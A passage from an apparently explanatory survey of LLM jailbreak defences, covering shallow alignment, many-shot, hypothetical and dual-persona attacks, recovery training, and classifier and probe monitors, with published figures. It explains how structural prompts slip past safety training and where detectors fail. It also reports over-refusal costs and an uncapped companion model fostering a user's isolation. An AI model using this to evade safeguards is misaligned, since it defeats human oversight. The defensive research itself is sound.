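Defences that act on activations could have side effects that are harder to notice. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the assistant end when users asked for a distinctive authorial voice or shared painful feelings. A cap might therefore make a villain's monologue blander or a companion more formal. Capping did no damage on their four ability tests, but these cover emotional intelligence and not role-play or creative writing, so the result doesn't extend to products that depend on those two skills. With the cap on, Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker, but it offered legal alternatives or refused when the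 user asked for unethical information. This suggests that a capped model can play a character without giving harmful help.

Companion products are the hardest case because their users want a personality other than the standard assistant's, yet the drift can harm them. In one simulated conversation without the cap, Qwen's replies promised an isolated user exclusive companionship and missed a possible reference to suicide. With the cap, the replies remained supportive and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. A companion service might set the cap around its own character instead of the default assistant, but Lu and colleagues did not try this.

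Judging the output restricts role-play the least, since it lets the model adopt any character and checks only what that character tells the user. The two critics could argue for as long as the customer liked, and the service would step in only if one of them revealed the ending.

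## How far training on output tokens protects against these attacks

A model that refused to write the heroine's letter on its own would spare the streaming service most of the filters and monitors described so far. Developers try to build such models through safety training, but there is a plausible argument that this training will fail against structural attacks:

1. Safety training changes a model only through the probabilities of the tokens in its responses.
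2. Most of the change falls on the first few tokens.
3. A structural prompt changes the context in which the model predicts those tokens.
4. The refusal the model has learned may therefore never begin.

Taken to its limit, the argument implies that training on output tokens cannot stop these attacks at all.

### What safety training adjusts

Token-level alignment is safety training that works by changing the probability of each next token of a response. For a prompt *x* and a response *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole response is a product:

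$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the common training methods share this structure. Supervised fine-tuning raises the sum for good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises it for a safe response relative to an unsafe one. Reinforcement learning scores a complete response, then makes its tokens more or less likely depending on the score.

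Suppose a refusal has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The model will produce the whole refusal about 36% of the time. Raising the first probability to 0.9 increases this to 66%, while raising the last one to 0.99 increases it to only 40%.

The first step of the argument is therefore correct, but it proves little, because everything a language model writes, including a refusal, comes from next-token probabilities. A model could always decline to write the heroine's letter by giving a high probability to the first words of a refusal. The form of the training doesn't rule this out, so the argument depends on which contexts the training covers.

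### Why the effect is strongest at the start

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training changes a model. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. At every position in the answer, they compared the next-token predictions of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position *k* is a sum over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

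$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that complies. If the trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the trained model later splits 60–40 and the base model 50–50, the divergence is only 0.02.

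On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Bach and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment.

The researchers also found that a base model needs only the first words of a refusal to appear safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when they made safety-trained models begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50%.

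Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the training data. People who write example responses don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to penalize.

#### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a further explanation. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction its response has already taken. Once a response has begun with an apology, even the base model will usually finish the refusal. In their formal version, for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model predicts each next token of the response with near certainty:

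$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\leq t}) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

A model learns little from a token it already expects. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability, so the push is 0.9 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Training therefore mostly changes the opening of a refusal, and the model's later predictions stay close to the base model's.

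The measurements support a weaker version of this. On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but the values Lyu and colleagues discuss are around 0.5, not close to 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing. That is a fair argument for consistency, but the push depends on the exact token's probability, and at 0.5 it is still half its maximum. Their proof also assumes that training has already fixed the opening, and the more training steps there are, the smaller it requires each step to be.

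Consistency probably explains only part of the pattern, and a lack of training examples in which a refusal follows a harmful opening probably explains much of the rest. Without such examples, a model gets no direct training in how to recover from a harmful opening, however uncertain its predictions are at that point.

### Depth and coverage

Shallow alignment best explains attacks in which the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged and supplies the first few words of the response for the model to continue. Structural attacks usually change the prompt instead and let the model write its own opening.

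The difference matters because shallow alignment concerns how far into a response the training has an effect, while structural attacks also depend on which prompts the model has learned to refuse. Suppose a developer trains the streaming assistant to refuse at any point in a response, but only when the customer has asked plainly how a film ends. A customer who asks for the heroine's letter might still get it. If the training instead affected only the first few tokens, but did so for every framing of the question, the assistant would begin a refusal each time and usually finish it.

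The argument therefore also depends on the premise that a structural prompt creates a context in which training has not made refusal likely. Shallow alignment can make a failure to refuse worse, because a model that has started to comply is unlikely to stop.

Qi and colleagues don't claim that shallow alignment explains every vulnerability. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, their co-author Prateek Mittal says deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient. It may not even be necessary against attacks that only change the prompt, since a shallow refusal that triggered on every harmful prompt would stop most of them.

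### Two ways training can miss a prompt

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and both help to fill in the missing premise.

Safety training can fail for two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a much wider range of text before safety training than during it, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. For example, it may be able to read a request in an encoding that safety training probably never included.

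Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing. Controlled changes to the prompts supported the explanation. For example, one attack told the model to start its response with words that a refusal was unlikely to follow, and it stopped working when those words were replaced with a neutral greeting.

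These categories are so broad that almost any successful jailbreak fits at least one of them after the fact. They are more useful for predicting the side effects of a fix. If safety training didn't cover a kind of prompt, training on similar prompts should help without much harm to other abilities. If the objectives compete, training the assistant to refuse more often should also make it worse at something customers want, such as writing letters from characters.

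#### Hypothetical framings

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates competing objectives with a harmful request posed as an educational question, where the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety. Similarly, in the request for the heroine's letter, writing well competes with keeping the ending secret, and a careless answer is well written but reveals the ending.

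The experiments on intention analysis support this reading, since models could often identify the harmful intention behind a disguised request they would otherwise have answered. Gaps in the training data could still contribute. If most of the harmful requests in a training set are plain questions, training does little to teach the model to refuse a harmful request framed as a fictional letter.

#### Many-shot prompts

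Both explanations also apply to many-shot prompts. Before safety training, a model learns to continue patterns, and when a prompt contains hundreds of forged replies, that habit conflicts with the training to refuse. Prompts this long are also probably rare in safety training. All the forged replies are part of *x* in the formula for the response's probability, so they can influence even the first token of the answer.

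The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the range of attack lengths in the training data matters a good deal. Anil and colleagues trained on short attacks and barely changed the slope of the power law, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery included much longer ones and flattened it on three of their four test sets.

#### Dual-persona prompts

Wei and colleagues classify DAN as a case of competing objectives. Its detailed character instructions exploit the model's training to follow instructions, and the label it requires at the start of the answer makes a refusal unlikely to follow. Shallow alignment helps explain why this version of the attack works, because the label changes how the response begins.

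In a two-voice answer, by contrast, the model does begin with a refusal. It would normally keep refusing to the end of the response to stay consistent, but here the prompt has already set up a second speaker. The forbidden text starts partway through the response, where safety training has changed the model least.

The last step of the original argument therefore doesn't hold for dual-persona attacks. But depth of training may matter more for them than for many-shot or hypothetical attacks, which is why capping activations along the Assistant Axis might help. It would be useful to compare how models with ordinary and deeper training respond to prompts that ask for a refusal first and an unrestricted answer second.

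### Evidence that ordinary training can work

The strongest evidence that training can stop structural attacks is that four of the six models in Pratap and colleagues' audit refused all the single-message attacks without any added defence. The models ran locally, so a hidden filter on a company's servers can't explain the refusals. They must have come mainly from training, which works by changing next-token probabilities.

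*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes current models as substantially robust to single-message jailbreaks, including handwritten ones, but much less secure in conversations over several turns. This second point matches the audit's results for decomposition attacks.

But a perfect score on public prompts can also mean that the test has become too easy. For this reason, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) left out standard benchmarks and assembled 2,500 harmful prompts from harder ones. On these, Qwen3-8B complied 86.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 26.5%. Attacks that repeatedly revise a prompt have also often succeeded against models that refuse the plain request, as PAIR did against GPT-4.1 mini.

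There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that training can prevent every jailbreak. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) shows that, under certain mathematical assumptions, stopping any small change to the input from turning a refusal into an answer trades off against keeping the model useful. The result doesn't quantify the risk for any real model.

### Training a model to recover

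Qi and colleagues proposed deepening alignment by training models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This training would teach the streaming assistant to stop if it had started to describe the last scene.

Another team tested ordinary and deeply trained versions of Gemma 2 9B in *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025). When made to continue from 500 tokens of harmful text, the ordinary version almost never recovered, while the deeply trained version refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark. This protection did not carry over to AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time on the deeply trained version and 92% on the ordinary one, a difference of one request out of 50.

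This is good evidence that depth and coverage are separate problems, at least for Gemma. On Llama 2 7B, however, deeper training improved resistance to attacks on the prompt, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to recover from harmful text at any point in its response. Training on harmful openings alone had given only partial protection at later positions. With the new training, PAIR's success rate fell from 7.5% to 1.0%, and that of TAP, a similar attack, fell from 5.5% to 1.0%. The original rates were already low. The comparison was also with the original model, not with one given the same amount of ordinary safety training, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra safety examples.

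#### Changing the order of the examples

A developer can also get more from the usual examples by presenting them in a better order. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (not the team behind Erase-and-Check), tested this with DPO. Each training example had a request, a safe response *y*<sup>+</sup> and an unsafe response *y*<sup>−</sup>. They first had the untrained model answer the request and turned its answer *ŷ* and the two responses into vectors *e* that represent their meaning. The score was the difference between two cosine similarities:

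$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-})$$

A high score means the model's answer is already close to the safe response, so the example is easy. Training moved from easy to hard examples in three stages, with harder examples added gradually within each stage. In each new stage, the model's progress was measured from where the previous stage had ended.

The researchers started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose original safety training had been removed. On three benchmarks unlike the training data, models given staged training produced harmful answers 9.9% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% for models trained with ordinary DPO. Five attacks succeeded on average 20.9% of the time against the models given staged training, compared with 37.4% against the DPO models. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or near zero, and scores on two tests of general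 ability changed by about three points at most.

Staged training also had a stronger effect later in the response. The researchers measured how much each model reduced the probability of the tokens in an unsafe response:

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with staged training.

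Attacks still worked a fifth of the time after this large reduction, which was measured on particular unsafe responses to test requests that resembled the training data. A model can comply in different words, and an attack can change the context in which it responds, so greater depth in this test doesn't guarantee a refusal in another context.

The improvement on types of harm that were rare in training may be just as important. For types that each made up less than 5% of the training examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5%, so the training apparently carried over to less familiar subjects. It is less clear that it also carries over to unfamiliar framings, because four of the five attacks tested either forced the opening of the response or searched for effective strings of tokens. Only PAIR rewrote the request in fluent prose, and the test did not include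 many-shot prompts.

### Checking again during the response

Any-Depth Alignment leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It relies on the markers that open the assistant's turn, because safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse right after them. The system pauses at intervals, copies the conversation, including the unfinished response, and adds these markers to the end of the copy. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original response and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues.

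The other version uses a probe that reads the model's activations at the inserted markers and stops the response if they indicate harm, so the model doesn't need to write extra text.

The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused to continue after 500 tokens of harmful text, in per cent.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
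| Deeper training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Inserted markers, new text | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Inserted markers, probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Checking every 25 tokens, the probe also reduced the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks on Gemma (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP) from more than 50% to 2%. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, even in long conversations.

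The model's activations help explain why checking later in the response works. Immediately after the prompt, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. As the response grew longer, they separated at the inserted markers but not at the last ordinary token. The model seems to represent the harm more clearly once part of the answer is visible, but it doesn't normally use this information.

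That supports the idea that a structural prompt can get past the decision at the start of a response, and suggests that safety training has taught the model more than is apparent from its answers. Any-Depth Alignment uses this learning by adding a second decision point, so its success is not evidence that training alone can do the same.

The study's threat models did not include many-shot prompts, which could be difficult for the version that generates new text. Hundreds of forged replies make the assistant more likely to comply whenever it begins a turn, and the inserted markers begin another one. The probe might be less vulnerable because it doesn't depend on what the model would write next. A two-voice prompt might even help the text-generating version, since the copy could begin with the refusal that the attacker requested.

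The streaming service would need new training data for the probe, which was trained to recognise harmful conversations in general, not film endings. The system would also have to check each stretch of text before showing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful tokens may get out before the response stops, and a few words can be enough to give away a film's ending.

### Making the decision explicit

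ShallowDefend uses the influence of the first tokens as a defence. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of the user's intention and then a decision to comply or refuse, so the decision is already in its context when it writes the reply.

Ma and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless. Because they knew which were which, they could use a simple rule to set the reward. The model received 1 if the decision in the last turn was right and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. Requiring a reply stopped the model from earning rewards with a decision alone. Another version used a separate model as the judge and also allowed the assistant to redirect the user safely.

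The table shows the results for the simple rule, in per cent. The average covers five sets of multi-turn attacks, including the human-written MHJ. The last two columns show refusals of harmless requests that may sound dangerous.

| Model | Version | Safe, average | Safe, MHJ | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
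| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Instructions only | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

Training made both models much safer than the instructions alone did, which is further evidence that changing next-token probabilities can help against attacks that contain no suspicious wording. Human-written attacks still succeeded about 41% of the time on Llama and 25% on Qwen.

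Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless XSB requests, though their scores on general knowledge and reasoning held up. Ma and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, but a novelist who writes about crime would probably find it substantial.

The explicit decision mattered more than the assessment before it. When the researchers removed the decision from the Llama version that had a separate judge, it became less safe than the original model against human-written attacks. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly led to more unnecessary refusals.

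Making one decision for the whole reply could help against a dual-persona prompt. The assistant would have to commit to refusing before either character spoke, which might prevent the film buff from answering after the apology. The study didn't test this. It also replayed fixed attack conversations, whereas an attacker who knew about the format could target the decision.

### Whether reasoning helps

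Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This should give them a chance to detect that the heroine's letter would reveal the ending, even if the request looked harmless at first.

Ri and colleagues found less benefit than this suggests. They studied four open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe that read the activations at the first token of the reasoning could already predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, even though the token itself was almost no help in predicting this.

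An early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. Many requests are easy to judge, and a model may be right to decide quickly. The researchers therefore also cut the reasoning short at different points and generated several answers from each partial version. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the remaining uncertainty is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. A constant split of about 95–5 would give that value. The rest of the reasoning seldom changed the outcome.

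In 15% to 34% of the samples, the reasoning looked like deliberation because it switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three became more likely to comply in general, and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

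Defences that add safety reminders to the reasoning, or train the model to reason about safety, mostly had the same problem. ThinkSafe, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, reducing unnecessary refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%.

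These results agree with those of ShallowDefend, where writing an assessment did little without a firm decision and greater safety came with more refusals. They don't rule out that reasoning can help, because the models were of moderate size, and when a switch in the reasoning had a significant effect, it moved the answer in the intended direction at least 87% of the time. Training that rewarded such switches might produce more of them, but Ri and colleagues leave this to future work.

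### How much of the claim survives

Training on output tokens can stop some structural attacks. Some trained models refuse every framed prompt in a large public collection, and one training method removed the advantage of extra shots at the lengths it covered. The limits seem to come from the training examples and how the model generalises from them, not from training on tokens.

Training a model to refuse one set of prompts does not guarantee that it will refuse requests with the same goal in a new context, and shallow alignment makes it harder for the model to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. Developers can train on a wider range of prompts, but attackers can keep inventing new framings, and at some point extra caution harms legitimate users more than it protects them.

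The problem is likely to be worse for rules specific to one product, which general safety training is unlikely to cover. The streaming assistant has to infer from one line in its system prompt that a letter between two sisters can break the rule. To train for this, the service will need its own examples of letters, essays and two-voice answers that break the rule, along with harmless ones the assistant should still write.

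## Detectors meant to cover all three kinds of attack

Operators would rather run one detector than separate ones for many-shot, hypothetical and dual-persona attacks. No published detector handles all three equally well. How well a detector performs depends largely on whether it reads the prompt, the response, the whole exchange or the model's activations.

A detector that checks only the prompt can act before the model writes anything. It works well for many-shot prompts aimed at dangerous content, but not for hypothetical framings, whose harm may appear only in the answer.

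A detector that reads the model's response works well for hypothetical framings, and for dual-persona answers as long as the refusal in one voice doesn't mislead it. It also helps against many-shot prompts, because a spoiler looks the same whether it follows two hundred forged replies or none.

Some responses look harmless without the prompt. If a customer asks whether the hero survives and the assistant answers "No", only a detector that reads the whole exchange can recognise the spoiler.

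Detectors that read a model's activations need the least extra computation, because the model produces activations anyway. FrameShield, for example, uses them to look for unusual framings. But only someone with access to the model's internals can build such a detector, and it may fail on text unlike its training examples.

### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are so rare in ordinary traffic that most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are attacks. A detector that catches 80% of attacks correctly flags 800. If it also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, it raises 49,950 false alarms, and only 1.6% of its flags are correct.

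In general, if a share π of prompts are attacks, and the detector catches a share *r* of attacks and flags a share *f* of harmless prompts, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows what happens when the detector improves.

| Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Hits | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
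| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44.5% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 88.9% |

Catching every attack barely increases the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises it to nearly half. That share also depends on how common attacks are. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, 7.4% of the flags from the detector in the third row would be correct.

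### Training a detector from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for Anthropic's Claude models from a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. It lists both permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, which it permits, and help with acquiring restricted chemicals, which it forbids. The streaming service's constitution could forbid naming the murderer and permit describing the cast, the premise and how frightening the film is.

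A language model without safety training writes requests that cover each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in known jailbreak formats. They also use a model to generate new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones. Finally, they add harmless text collected from contractors.

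This approach suits structural attacks because each example keeps its label when its form changes. Training on the same forbidden goal in many framings can teach the detector to recognize the goal itself. Coverage still depends on which framings people and models included when generating the data.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the response. After each token, the response classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Later in training, the researchers scored this classifier on its highest estimate so far, because a service can't take back a decision to stop. With a threshold of 0.6 and successive estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the response ends at the third token, regardless of the lower fourth estimate.

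#### Results with people attacking the system

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

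The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so its resistance is weak evidence of how well a usable product would resist attacks. The researchers then wrote more rules about permitted content, added training data and reset the thresholds. The improved version, built to block chemical weapons content, cut the success rate of software-generated attacks, including types left out of the training data, from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and the computing needed to answer users rose by 23.7%.

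Participants tried role-play and DAN prompts as well as prompts with a few forged examples, but many-shot jailbreaking wasn't among the successful attacks. The paper doesn't report how many people tried many-shot jailbreaking, so its success rate can't be calculated.

In a separate comparison using a sample of the participants' prompts, the success rate was about 14% with safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the response classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the system.

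One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier had flagged the response.

### Reading the prompt and response together

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. Further testing had shown that attackers could get past the older pair with answers that look harmless on their own. The new classifier first checks the prompt, then rechecks the conversation as each batch of response tokens arrives.

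It was more robust but cost about 50% more to run than the older system. Most of the later work therefore went into making it cheaper by using a cascade. A cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a better, more expensive second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only selects exchanges for a second check.

If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange and passes on a share *p* to a second stage that costs *c*₂, the average cost is

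$$c = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In the first version of the cascade, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With *c*₂ set to 1, the average cost per input is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so improving the second stage further would have saved little.

#### A probe as the first stage

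The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which multiplies the protected model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. With *c*₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average compute in the formula falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

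Training the probe was awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange. If the heroine's letter opens with two paragraphs about the weather and ends with the hero's funeral, the label "harmful" covers the weather too. A probe trained equally on every token would learn to distrust letters about the weather. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes, and give each position *t* a weight based on its average score $\bar z_t$:

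$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

They set the constant τ to 1. If three positions score −3, −1 and 4, the last one gets more than 99% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly affects the training. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts the most weight on the most suspicious-looking position, which penalizes false alarms.

When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

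$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so the classifier's negative score narrowly outweighs the probe's positive one. Combining the two works better than using either alone because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe was nearly as good as the Haiku classifier at catching recorded jailbreaks, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

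#### The figures for four systems

People attacked all four versions, this time trying to get answers to eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The compute figures are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
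|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. In a trial that recorded its decisions without acting on them, it would have refused 0.05% of exchanges in a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

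Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the exchange classifier and the probe.

The evidence for greater robustness is promising but limited. In 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a way to get all eight questions answered at half detail, and only one attack was high-risk. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk attacks, but there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, although they needed considerable effort and automated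 tools.

None of the results are broken down by type of attack, so they can't show whether fictional settings or second personas got further than other attacks. They also cover only weapons capable of mass casualties. Few customers ask about that subject, so a classifier can be strict without blocking many legitimate requests.

### From short prompts to long ones

Google DeepMind built similar probes for Gemini and found that they can fail almost completely on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the prompt. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, in which a harmful request appeared beside or between large amounts of ordinary code. Many of the long prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about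 a million tokens.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false positives on long prompts, because the probe has more chances to be wrong. If each of 90,000 separate ten-token stretches has a one in 100,000 chance of being wrongly scored as harmful, and these errors are independent, the probe will flag 59% of harmless prompts of that length.

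The probe that the researchers selected for further tests is a compromise. It gives each token *j* a score *v*<sub>j</sub> and a weight *a*<sub>j</sub>, takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

It does this with ten sets of weights and scores. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of other probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

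| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average (attention probe) | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
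| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The attention probe can learn to give important tokens more weight, but it still divides the total weight among all the tokens in the prompt, so it too missed most of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts fixed this but raised the training cost 22-fold, largely because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The selected probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts.

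The long-prompt results may underrate averaging and overrate the selected probe when it comes to many-shot attacks. Kramár and colleagues hid one request in a mass of harmless code, but a plain many-shot prompt has harmful text from beginning to end, so averaging should dilute it much less. Ten suspicious tokens are enough to set off the selected probe, however, so a version trained on spoilers would probably wrongly flag the moderator who pastes in 200 labelled reviews.

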